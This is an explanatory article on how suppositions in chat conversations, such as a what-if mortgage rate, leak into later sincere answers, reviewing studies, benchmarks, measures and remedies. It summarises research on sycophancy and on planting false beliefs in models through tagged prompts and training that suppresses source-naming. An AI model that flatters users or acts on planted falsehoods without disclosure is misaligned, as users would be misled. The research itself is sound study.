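# Techniques for stopping conversational premises from leaking into sincere answers

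## How a supposition turns up later as a fact

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue the text it receives. People ask these assistants factual questions, and also ask them to suppose things, such as a lower interest rate, a war that went the other way, or a plan that the user later rejects. A problem arises when the user returns to a real question and the assistant answers as though the supposition still held. Researchers and developers have several remedies, from marking off the hypothetical with a label to training the model further. A good remedy must also avoid over-correction, in which the assistant disputes or ignores a supposition that the user was entitled to make.

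A user with a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage at a fixed 6% mentions the loan and asks an assistant what the monthly payment would be at 3%. The assistant answers $1,264.81. Later, after the conversation has moved on to other topics, the user asks how much to budget each month for the mortgage next year. The payment at 6% is $1,798.65, so an assistant that repeats $1,264.81 leaves the user short by $533.84 a month, or $6,406.08 over the year.

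The 3% rate is a premise, something the participants in a conversation take as given, whether or not anyone believes it. The frame is the part of the conversation in which the user means the premise to hold, such as a story, a thought experiment or, here, a what-if calculation. Closing the frame means ending the supposition, which a user can do outright ("back to my actual loan") or, as here, by plainly moving on to a real question. The budget figure is a sincere answer, one that the assistant offers as true of the real world and that the user may rely on. Carryover is the effect of a premise on a sincere answer after its frame has closed. It can occur even when the figure is right, as when an assistant correctly gives $1,798.65 but then suggests investing the $533.84 "saved" each month, a saving that exists only at the 3% rate.

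It sometimes takes judgment to tell whether a frame has closed. If the user had asked about next year's budget in the message right after the 3% question, they might have meant it as part of the what-if and wanted the $1,264.81 figure.

### What the model receives at each turn

The model keeps no record of a conversation between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers whose software calls Claude, explains that by default each request must contain the full conversation history, including the model's own past replies, with the newest user message at the end. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so that the developer sends only what is new (Anthropic's version is still in beta). Storing the messages this way does not shorten the list, and OpenAI still bills every earlier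 message in the chain as input.

When the model answers the budget question, its input also contains the 6% loan, the 3% question, the reply of $1,264.81, the holiday and the boiler. Each message has a label for its sender, but no label records that a frame has closed, so the model has to infer that from the words.

Telling the assistant to forget the 3% does not clear it from the input either. That instruction is added to the end of the message list, and every earlier message remains. The model may well comply, but only by disregarding text it still receives. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), from researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft Research, identifies this weakness in corrections that software appends to a conversation, since the old content remains visible and may still anchor the next answer.

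Very long conversations are a partial exception because they may not fit in the context window, the most text that a model can handle at once. Anthropic puts this at up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for some models, and earlier turns stay complete inside it. Chat applications may manage the space by dropping the oldest messages first. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes another option, which is to summarize the conversation automatically once it nears a set length. Either method could remove the evidence that a figure was hypothetical. Dropping the oldest messages can delete the user's message about the 6% loan but keep the later reply of $1,264.81. A summary can keep "mortgage, 3%, $1,264.81" but leave out the "what if".

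The same design also lets developers intervene, because the list of messages is ordinary text that the software can change before sending. Anthropic even lets developers write the earlier "assistant" messages.

### Three routes from premise to answer

The simplest way a supposition can turn into a fact is through the user's own words. If a user asks "What would it be at 3%?", the question stays in the transcript, and a model can later use the 3% without accounting for the "would". In this case, at least, the word that marks the supposition is right next to the number.

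A supposition can also persist through the model's own earlier replies, though this route is less obvious. A reply may begin with "at 3%" and continue for several paragraphs about a payment of $1,264.81, a lighter monthly burden and room for a bigger emergency fund. Most of those sentences neither mention the rate nor show that they are hypothetical, so a filter that searches for "3%" would miss them. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, use the term "context pollution" for errors and habits that spread from a model's past replies into its later ones. In one real conversation from their data, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a flat map, and three turns later asked for a rival method, t-SNE, instead. With its earlier reply in view, the model copied a distance setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code,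 which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when it couldn't see that reply. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* illustrates the problem with a support agent that wrongly takes a customer's prepaid balance to be zero, and returns to that reading after the customer has corrected it. Both cases show text from an earlier reply influencing a later one after the user has moved on, and a reply full of 3% arithmetic could have the same effect, although neither case involves a supposition that the user set and then closed.

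Saved memory can carry a premise out of the conversation where it began, because the assistant keeps information from past conversations and supplies it to the model in later ones. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps among the sources from which ChatGPT may draw what seems relevant to a reply. An older OpenAI help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, compares the process to custom instructions, in that relevant information from past conversations may go into new ones. Claude also carries what it has saved into new conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, for example, the next conversation starts with the new date. Users don't have to ask for this. Claude saves information on its own, and OpenAI's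 *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT builds memory from many chats in the background.

If the assistant saves the line "the user has a 3% mortgage", the entry loses the "what if" and the rest of the transcript. A new conversation may not mention the 6% that could contradict it. Opening a new chat clears the old transcript but not the saved premise. Deleting the old chat may not remove the premise either, since both companies warn that a saved memory can outlast the conversation it came from.

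The remedies address different routes by which a supposition turns up later as a fact. In the table, a "ledger" is a written record of which premises are in force, kept inside or outside the model.

| Remedy | User's words | Model's earlier replies | Saved memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking where the frame opens and closes | Labels the premise | Labels replies inside the marks | Helps only if the label survives saving |
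| Keeping a ledger | Adds a current record; old text stays | Adds a current record; old text stays | Helps only if later chats receive the ledger |
| Asking about or checking a premise before answering | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can catch it, if the check covers remembered facts |
| Answering again from a clean context | Removes the misleading text | Removes the misleading text | No effect while memory stays on |
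| Keeping suppositions out of memory | No effect | No effect | Prevents the entry |
| Deleting saved entries | No effect | No effect | Removes the entry afterwards |
| Training the model to let go | Changes how the model uses the text | Changes how the model uses the text | May help, if training includes remembered facts |

Even after a user gets the budget corrected in the current chat, the 3% figure can reappear next week if the assistant saved it before the correction.

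Users often want a premise kept. Someone who asks for the payment at 3% may then ask for the total interest and the effect of a shorter term, and expects every answer to use 3% until the hypothetical ends. Forgetting everything said earlier would disrupt those conversations. It would also make the sincere answer wrong, because the budget figure depends on the $300,000 and the 6% that the user gave earlier.

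Experiments with cruder deletion had similar results. Huang and colleagues judged that 36.4% of user turns in real conversations could be answered from the current message alone, yet deleting all earlier messages still lowered answer quality substantially. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports that dropping only the assistant's messages cut every model's score to 0% on a test of software tool use, because the results of earlier tool calls were only in those messages.

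### How accumulated text shifts a model's answers

The mortgage example concerns a single number. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied more broadly whether a model's positions change as text of any kind builds up in its input. They asked a model a question, gave it something to do, and then asked the question again. They use "stated belief" for the model's answer to a direct question, such as a choice between a supporting and an opposing statement, and "behaviour" for what it does in a task that implies a position. In one such task, the model works at a border checkpoint and must approve or deny an applicant whose documents are missing. A second model then judges which view of immigration the decision reflects.

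Some of the activities were designed to change the model's position. Two models debated each other, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds, on 30 safety questions and 30 moral dilemmas. After debate, GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 44.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9% and GPT-OSS-120B in 24.4%. When the persuader relied on facts and data, GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 72.7% of cases.

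In other tasks, which were not meant to persuade, the same four models plus Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched it on the web. They answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control before and after. After reading, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated beliefs and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 18.4%, while the other four models changed between 6.7% and 13.5%. Research had less effect, from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4, perhaps because the research software tended to collect short excerpts and summaries.

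Some answers would probably change if a model were simply asked the same question twice, so the direction of the changes matters as much as their number. In *The malleable mind* (AIhub, 2026), a plain-language account of the study, Geng reports that models moved towards conservative positions after conservative texts and towards progressive positions after progressive ones. The account opens by describing Grok 4 as "trained" on the texts, but the model only received them as input and its parameters stayed the same. The study is relevant to carryover mainly because a transcript also reaches a model as input.

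The study is relevant, but it does not measure how often a supposition carries over as a fact. None of its experiments included a closed hypothetical, in which a premise is supposed and then dropped before the second question. The debaters and political authors were arguing for their positions, and a model that changes its answer after a good argument has not necessarily made a mistake, whereas a real budget at 3% is wrong. Geng and colleagues also asked their second question immediately after the activity, so their percentages cannot show whether an effect would last through a conversation about holidays and boilers.

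In one study, a model's stated beliefs and behaviour did not always change together. After debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated beliefs but 40.0% of its actions. By analogy, an assistant might answer "6%" when the user asks for the current rate and still base a budget on $1,264.81, a figure calculated from the supposed rate, so a test has to check the budget too.

The researchers also tried to find which sentences caused the shifts. For Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, but this did not consistently reduce the shifts. Giving the models only those sentences did not reliably reproduce the shifts either. The researchers concluded that the broader framing of the material mattered more than particular facts. If suppositions work similarly, removing the one line that mentions a 3% mortgage rate could leave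 part of the effect behind. This is conjecture, though, and a mortgage rate is much narrower than a political outlook.

The models in the study date from 2025. Geng's account gives little reason to expect later models to shift less, because the more capable models in the study often shifted further. She attributes this to their absorbing the accumulated text more deeply.

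## How to test a remedy without rewarding refusal

An assistant that refused every hypothetical would never carry one into a later answer. If a user with a 6% mortgage asked what the payment would be at 3%, it would reply that the rate is 6%. If the user then asked for next year's budget, it would use the correct rate. A test that counted only budget mistakes would give this assistant a perfect score, even though it wouldn't help someone decide whether to refinance.

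The same problem appears in research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user who is wrong. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. When the user then suggested the correct answer ("I think the answer is..."), models with extra training against sycophancy accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) scores resistance to unsupported pressure separately from updating on real evidence, and reports that remedies often improved one but worsened the other. A remedy for carryover could fail in the same way, though neither study concerns suppositions.

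### Two measures

Carryover is the rate of premise-following answers after the frame closes, minus the rate of the same answers after a matched conversation that never set the premise. In the mortgage case, a premise-following answer is a budget that uses $1,264.81 or counts on the $533.84 "saved". The matched conversation would include the same loan, holiday and boiler, but not the 3% interest rate. The subtraction is needed because a model can give the same wrong answer for other reasons, such as an arithmetic error or, with an invented history, a common misconception.

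Frame use is the rate of answers that correctly follow the premise while the frame is open. A correct answer for the payment at 3% must use the $300,000 and the 30 years as well as the new rate.

Scoring answers by keyword search can penalize a good reply for mentioning the premise it rejects. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted false facts and preferences in AI agents and then looked for them in the replies. For false facts, a keyword search had an 83% false-positive rate, measured against the verdicts of a second language model. The search flagged replies such as "NOT Lyon, but Paris" because they contain the word "Lyon". Similarly, a search for "$1,264.81" would mark the reply "$1,798.65, not the $1,264.81 from your 3% example" as a failure, even though it gives the user what they need.

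A model's statements can also fail to match its behavior after a correction. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave two Gemini models ambiguous requests, clarified them a turn later, and scored acknowledgement separately from revision. In coding tasks the models acknowledged the clarification 93.5% of the time and revised their work 86.4% of the time. In writing tasks they acknowledged it 84.0% of the time and revised their work 94.3% of the time. An opening like "Right, back to your actual loan" should therefore earn no credit. Recording how many sincere answers are correct also helps, because an assistant that declines the budget question shows no carryover either.

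### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester writes 200 items and runs each one in three conversations: one that sets up a premise and then ends it, a matched one that never sets it up, and one that asks a question while the premise is still in effect. The tester does this for the untreated assistant and for two remedies. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Premise-following answers after the frame closes | Same answers, premise never set | Carryover | Frame use |
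|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 60 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 25 points | 90% |
| Remedy A | 20 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 5 points | 60% |
| Remedy B | 30 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 10 points | 88% |

A prevents 5 more carryover errors than B per 100 sincere questions, but it spoils 28 more answers per 100 hypothetical ones. In total, A spoils four hypothetical answers in ten, while the untreated assistant spoiled one in ten. If users ask both kinds of question equally often, A is better than B only if a carryover error does more than 5.6 times as much harm as a spoiled hypothetical answer (28 divided by 5). If hypothetical questions are three times as common, the figure rises to about 17. A service that calculates drug doses might accept that tradeoff, but B is the better choice for a general assistant.

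Sampling error further weakens the case for A. If the items are independent, the 95% interval for carryover is about 0 to 10 points for A and about 4 to 16 for B. The 5-point gap between them has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so B may have no more carryover than A. The gap in frame use is 28 points, with a margin of error of about 8, so A almost certainly does more damage.

The test is less informative about whether B does any damage. B's drop from 90% to 88% has a margin of about 6 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from nothing to 8 points. The tester would need about 1,000 items per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference in carryover, although comparing the two remedies item by item would usually reduce that number. Very small tests can be badly misleading. In one of Wang's experiments, a planted fact never surfaced in ten runs, but the 95%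 confidence interval for how often it would surface still reached 28%.

### Intent-Eval

The closest controlled design to this is Intent-Eval, a benchmark from *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It has 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and calls to software tools, adapted from an earlier study of how models get lost in conversation. A simulated user reveals each task one piece at a time. In one task, a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each bag weighs 50 pounds and a pound costs $1.50, so the chef spends $300. After the user mentions the 4 bags, the conversation follows one of four courses. The accuracies are means over eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and several smaller open models.

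| Condition | What the user adds | Correct answer | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | $300 | 55.43% |
| Neutral | Two questions about the number of bags | $300 | 51.00% |
| Retained | Proposes 2 bags, then rejects the change | $300 | 47.37% |
| Revised | Proposes 2 bags, then accepts the change | $150 | 49.88% |

The Revised condition guards against rewarding stubbornness. A model that ignored every proposed change would do well on Retained and fail here.

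The Neutral condition serves as the matched conversation. Accuracy falls by 8.06 points from Original to Retained, but it already falls by 4.43 points in Neutral, where the user only asks a question such as why the number of bags matters. That leaves 3.63 points for the proposal and its rejection. Without this control, a tester would attribute all 8.06 points to the rejected proposal. A remedy that only shortened conversations might then recover the 4.43 points and be mistaken for a cure for carryover.

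The control can also give odd results. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88% in Original, 81% in Retained and only 58% in Neutral, so the subtraction would give it negative carryover. Questions about a function's name may disrupt a programming task in a way that a rejected proposal does not. A single model's result is also noisier than the averages suggest. With 414 tasks per condition, a rough margin on the difference between two conditions is 7 points, about twice the 3.63 in question. A developer who runs Intent-Eval on one assistant, once before a remedy and once after, could easily mistake chance for improvement.

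Chen and colleagues also put each task into a single message. Accuracy was then 91.73% on the original tasks and 90.85% on the revised ones, so the changes themselves did not make the tasks harder. When the message also contained a proposed change and its rejection, accuracy fell to 84.21%. The fault can therefore occur within a single message, though spreading a task over several turns lowers accuracy far more than any proposal does.

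Carryover requires a particular kind of wrong answer, so lower accuracy alone doesn't establish it. For a closer measure, the researchers took cases that models solved in Original and failed in Retained. Ten models made 748 of these new errors, and 446 of them (59.63%) contained the rejected content. In one, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then rejected it. GPT-5.6 Luna used the $0.90 anyway and reported a difference of $8 instead of $6.

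That example is clear-cut, but the 59.63% probably includes some weaker ones. The automatic check looked for the rejected value anywhere in the final response, including explanations and code comments, so it could count a reply that mentioned the value without relying on it. The researchers ran this check only on errors in Retained and Revised. Comparing those with Neutral errors, where the user never mentions the other value, would show how often the value appears by chance.

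Repeated proposals do more harm. On the 372 tasks that allowed four different changes to the same requirement, four rounds of proposing and rejecting lowered accuracy by 20.77 points on average across four models, while four rounds of neutral questions lowered it by 8.13. The first round usually did the most damage. More conversation did not help models recover. After a single rejected proposal, four rounds of neutral questions lowered accuracy by another 2.72 points.

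Intent-Eval does not measure frame use, because its user never asks a hypothetical question, such as what 2 bags would cost, and then returns to the real order. The closest condition is an accepted change, but that permanently replaces the old requirement. The researchers tested Intent-OPSD, the training method in the same paper, on these conditions, so the same limit applies to it.

### Whether a model can follow a premise at all

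Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested something close to frame use. They ask, for example, which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside what it knows about where Paris is but still use its knowledge that the tower is in Paris. It can fail by ignoring the premise and answering "France", or by ignoring everything except the premise and giving whatever place it names, even when the question is about something unrelated.

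Their main experiment tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 (in reasoning mode) on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing scores 50%. They varied how the premise related to the model's stored knowledge. Accuracy was 90% or better when the premise repeated known facts. It was between 60% and 75% when the premise added a new link (heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables, so does heavy rain improve his health?). It fell to nearly 50% when the premise contradicted stored knowledge, as in a world where heavy rain makes deserts expand and the question is whether it helps cacti grow. The questions may have caused some of these errors, since a careful person could dispute the answer about cacti. Models have also improved since 2025, so the figures are more useful as a guide to what can go wrong than as estimates for current assistants.

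After extra training on 160 examples, GPT-4o reached about 90% on premises that added a link, but hardly improved on contradictory ones. Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on an invented set of facts, and then on counterfactual questions. These models quickly learned to repeat the name in the premise. They never became good at questions where the premise was irrelevant, such as where the Eiffel Tower would be if New York were in Canada, even though such questions made up a third of their training examples. A frame-use test should include questions like these, because otherwise a model that only repeats the premise can look competent.

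A test should also distinguish an ignored premise from a plain mistake. *KOR-Bench* (2024), a set of reasoning puzzles, counts "real-life answers", which are true in the world but wrong under the puzzle's invented rule. Chat models gave such answers at most 15% of the time, and models without chat training up to 36.8%. Sometimes a model contradicts even a harmless premise. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a small Mistral model is told that Li Wei lives in Russia, is asked who lives there, and replies that Li Wei does not.

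That study suggests a trade-off between knowing facts and setting them aside, because models followed counterfactual contexts worse in the languages in which they recalled facts best. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, found the reverse in English, where models that knew a fact better were better at overriding it. A well-informed assistant may therefore be good or bad at hypotheticals, so each remedy needs its own measurement of frame use.

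### Closed fictions and false facts

Li and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a test in which a false premise ends before a factual question. They gave a model a sentence supposing that cats were vegetarians, followed by one that began "In reality, families feed cats with", and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish". They also measured the preference for "cabbages" while the supposition still held and with no supposition. These three conditions are enough to compute rough versions of both measures from their larger set of 10,720 generated items.

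| Model | Prefers "cabbages" with frame open (frame use) | After "In reality" | With no premise | Carryover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 28.0% | 14.7% | 13.3 points |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 58.1% | 36.6% | 21.5 points |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 57.3% | 47.2% | 10.1 points |
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 51.9% | 31.5% | 20.4 points |
| BERT | 34.2% | 39.4% | 35.2% | 4.2 points |

BERT has the least carryover in the table, but only because the supposition barely affected it. GPT-3 has three times as much carryover but is the better model for hypotheticals.

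These models date from 2022 or earlier, and the test compares two words, whereas a chat assistant would write a whole answer. The control is also weaker than a matched conversation because it has no preceding sentence. The results also varied with the test items. On a smaller hand-written set, GPT-3's carryover was 37.5 points, which the researchers suspect is partly because the misleading words were closer to the answer.

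In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model a scripted conversation in which an assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%. A test that asked only general-knowledge questions after the fiction would have missed nearly all of the effect.

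However, the role-play was still under way when those questions came. In a follow-up, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asks for a review of the conversation and the assistant criticises its own replies. The model's internal activity, which normally separates true answers from false ones, moved back towards normal but did not fully recover. An openly labelled science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely disturbed that activity. This is encouraging for people who ask assistants for stories, though internal activity is an indirect guide to what a model will answer.

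*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers a useful way to score such answers. Its follow-up questions test indirectly whether the model accepts a false claim, by asking something whose answer should differ if it does, as the budget question does for the 3% rate. But the persona stays in force, so the study does not show what happens after the user ends it. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models followed false statements that nobody meant as fiction 31% of the time, even when instructed to correct them.

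No published test appears to measure both carryover and frame use for a closed fiction in a current chat assistant. Most of the controlled evidence on withdrawn content comes from tests that withdraw task requirements in mathematics, code and other structured work. We can only infer that a remedy that works there will also work for stories and false facts.

There are reasons to expect differences in both directions. A model has no stored knowledge of how many bags a chef bought, so once the 2 is gone it has only an earlier message to rely on. With an invented history, it can also use what it learned in training. Li and colleagues have some evidence that this matters. When they replaced "cats" with "pets", whose diet is not common knowledge, GPT-3's carryover on the larger set was 26.2 points, about double the figure for cats. By that reasoning, a user's own mortgage rate is at more risk than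 the date of a famous battle, and Intent-Eval is a better guide to the mortgage case.

A rejected proposal in Intent-Eval takes up two messages, but an invented history can run for pages, much of it in the assistant's own words. When Geng and colleagues had one model try to persuade another, stated beliefs shifted early and then levelled off, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A test built on one-line suppositions could therefore understate how much a long story affects later answers.

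## Marking where a supposition begins and ends

The easiest remedy is to state in the conversation where a supposition starts and stops. The message list doesn't otherwise mark these points, so without such a statement the model has to infer from a change of subject that the 3% mortgage rate no longer applies. All the earlier messages stay in the model's input.

A user can carry out the procedure's four steps by typing a few more words, and a developer can build most of them into the software.

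| Step | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Name the frame when it opens | "What would it be at 3%?" | "For this calculation only, suppose my rate is 3%. My real rate is 6%." |
| Put its content in a labelled block | A reply that says "Your payment is $1,264.81, which frees up $533.84 a month" | A reply headed "Hypothetical: 3% rate" that says "The payment would be $1,264.81" and finishes with "End of hypothetical" |
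| Close it in words | "OK, thanks." | "That's the end of the 3% example. My actual loan is still at 6%." |
| Ask the next question about the real world | "What should I budget for the mortgage?" | "What should I budget each month next year for my actual mortgage, at 6%?" |

The opening should also fit how long the user wants the premise to last. "For this calculation only" suits a single question. Someone who also wants the total interest at 3% needs wider wording, such as "until I say the example is over", because an assistant that took the narrow wording literally would calculate the interest at 6%.

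The labelled block is mainly for the assistant's own replies, where paragraphs of arithmetic based on the 3% rate can follow a single mention of it. A user can ask for the heading, or a developer can ask for it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software sends before the conversation. The software could also add the heading and the end line to a stored reply before it sends the conversation back to the model.

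The last step may account for most of the benefit. A question that mentions "my actual mortgage, at 6%" gives the model the right rate, so the budget would probably be correct even after a badly marked hypothetical. A tester should therefore add the steps one at a time. Users are also unlikely to take the last step when they most need it, since someone who has forgotten about the 3% has no reason to rule it out. This is a good reason to let the software do the labelling.

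Researchers have tested pieces of this procedure, but apparently not the whole of it on a supposition that a user set and then closed.

### Whether labels change later answers

*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers asked two small models, Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, factual questions that the models could answer, then pushed a false answer until the models agreed with it. They replayed each of the 167 resulting conversations with altered wording and asked the question again. When the history still asserted the false claim and the model's own reply still agreed with it, the models gave the false answer in 70 of the 167 (42%). When both the user's messages and the model's reply presented the claim as an unverified quotation, the models gave the false answer in 13 (8%).

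That is a large drop, and it is in actual answers. But the label can't be credited with all of it, because the rewritten history warned that the claim was unverified and also no longer had anyone endorsing it. Llama was much more sensitive to the change than Qwen. "Unverified" is also a different label from "hypothetical", and the researchers did not check whether the models could still reason from the quoted claim if a user wanted them to. Still, the result suggests labelling the assistant's reply as well as the user's question.

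A label can also help a model track where a claim came from. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements inside a tag named "facts" in the system prompt. They wanted the model to treat these statements as its own knowledge, because safety researchers sometimes need a model to believe something untrue about its situation during a test. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the statement without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. The belief rate on simple questions was 0.09 for Qwen3-8B before extra training.

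A low belief rate can mean that the model rejected the statement or that it used the statement and named the source, and both happened. In one set of 80 false facts, the untrained model acted on the fact in 30% of responses and did so without naming the source in 8%, so it named the source in roughly three in four of the responses that used the fact. Sutradhar and Roger report that on tasks that required applying the fact, such as debugging code or estimating a quantity, the model almost always named the prompt as the source when it went along with the fact.

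Further training can remove this separation. The researchers trained the model on news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false fact as true, each preceded by that fact in the tag. On false facts not seen in training, the belief rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after 10,000. Another round of training, which rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source, reduced source-naming further. Before training, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the model's internal activity when it processed a false fact in the tag. Afterwards they were about as rare as for true facts.

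The effect was weaker in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After the same kind of training on documents, it acted on about 90% of tagged facts, but it left the source unnamed when doing so at most 20% of the time.

An ordinary chat model often kept a tagged claim apart from its own knowledge even though the tag called the claim a fact, which is mildly encouraging for someone marking a hypothetical. But a developer who trains a model on labelled blocks should check afterwards that it still keeps labelled claims separate. Naming a premise's source also doesn't remove the premise from the answer. An assistant that replies "based on the 3% in your example, budget $1,264.81" lets the user trace the mistake, but it is still wrongly using the hypothetical rate in a sincere answer.

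Labels can also fail in the other direction, when a model won't answer within the supposition. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) tested ten instructions for getting a model to answer from a passage that placed Paris in Asia, each with and without a demand for a one-word answer. Only four of the twenty attempts worked. "Hypothetically" and a role-play instruction failed both times. "This is fiction" worked when the model was limited to one word, but failed when it could write more. The test used one item and a small model, so the failure rate means little for current assistants. Still, it shows that an opening label that seems clear to a person may not be enough to make a model answer within the supposition. A mortgage rate should be easier, since a model has no stored knowledge of the user's loan to contradict it.

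The choice of model may matter more than the wording. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, presented the same false claims to three models in five ways. One model almost never or almost always adopted the claims, depending on how they were presented, while GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted them. The researchers did not count an answer as adoption if it stayed within an explicit "if we accept" clause, which is the kind of wording a labelled reply should use. A label that prevents carryover in one model may therefore be unnecessary in another.

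### Undeclared roles and labelled stories

Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemma 3 answered every question about chakras wrongly after a role-play about them. They also measured how the conversation affected the model's internal representation of what is true. Their method helps explain why an openly labelled story might do less damage.

The researchers began with yes-or-no questions on basic science and other general topics, half of which had "yes" as the true answer. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its internal activity as it processed that one-word answer. Then they fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, to predict from the activity whether the answer was true. The classifier defines a direction in the space of the model's activity, and the further an answer lies along it, the more strongly the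 model represents that answer as factual. They kept back 10% of the questions to check the fit.

The classifier separated true answers from false ones in an empty conversation, but when a user declared "opposite day" and asked for the reverse of every real answer, it put the false answers on the factual side. It might have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day conversations to the training data so that the direction had to track truth even when the game called for false answers.

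To summarize how well the direction separates true answers from false ones, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

Here φ is the classifier's score for an answer, and the sum runs over all the questions in a set. In an invented example, the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means that, on the whole, the model represents the false answers as factual.

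After the chakra role-play, the margin for questions about chakras was negative. After a conversation about the model's own consciousness, the margin for questions on that subject was also negative, and accuracy on them fell from 86.4% to 36.4%. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same in both cases.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adjusts its internal activity to fit the role it is playing. That would explain why general facts held, since the role of a mystic includes views on chakras but not on whether sound crosses a vacuum. The opposite-day game fits this account because its rule covers every question, and accuracy on general science questions fell from 99% to 11.8%. While the game is on, those wrong answers are what the user asked for. A scripted debate in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious also fits, because the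 margin swung back and forth as the speaking part changed. If the account is right, a premise with a stated, narrow scope should disturb fewer later answers than an open-ended one, though the researchers did not test this.

The story about a civilization inside the sun, by contrast, hardly changed the margin. A story about a language model, also named Gemma, that becomes conscious changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the role-plays did.

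The comparison can't show that the word "story" protected the model, because the stories differed from the role-plays in more than their labels. In the role-plays, the assistant made claims in the first person over several turns, while in the stories it wrote about others in response to a single request. A fair test would use the same role-play twice, once with an opening such as "let's pretend" and once without, and would end it before asking the questions.

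Lampinen and colleagues also recorded the model's activity while it processed an answer they had supplied, and they could not show that this activity causes the answers the model gives by itself. They report how accurately Gemma answered after the role-plays, but not after the stories.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives some support to open labelling. It used system prompts that named a historical figure and described the person's era, manner of speech and limits of knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B adopted the identity in every trial, yet a similar measure of its internal sense of truth changed little. The prompts declared these roles at the start, whereas the assistant in the chakra conversation drifted into its role. The two studies also used different models, topics and ways of measuring, so the declaration may not be the reason for the difference in results.

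These results make it reasonable to label a fiction openly, since the label takes almost no effort and may help, but they don't justify relying on it.

### Closing statements

A statement that closes a supposition doesn't remove the premise from the model's input. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, measured how much influence a statement keeps after it is explicitly corrected. In one example, the text puts a meeting on Thursday, corrects the day to Monday, and then begins a sentence confirming the day. Ding compared the probabilities a model gave to "Thursday" and "Monday". In the control, the first sentence instead put a dinner on Thursday, so the model had seen the word just as often but without any correction.

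In eight of nine models, the odds of the old value against the new one were about 1.8 to 10 times as high as in the control. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they were lower than in the control. Even a tenfold rise would leave "Thursday" a rare answer if its odds started at 1 in 1,000. The effect would matter more where the right answer is less obvious, such as when the user asks for a budget some time after a 3% example.

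Ding also traced how the old value reached the answer. In three of the models, much of the influence came directly from the original statement. In the other six, blocking that direct route made no difference, and the influence disappeared only when Ding stopped all the later text, including the correction, from drawing on the original statement. In those models, a closing statement can pass on some of what it is meant to cancel. Ding concludes that adding a correction is a weaker intervention than removing the text it corrects.

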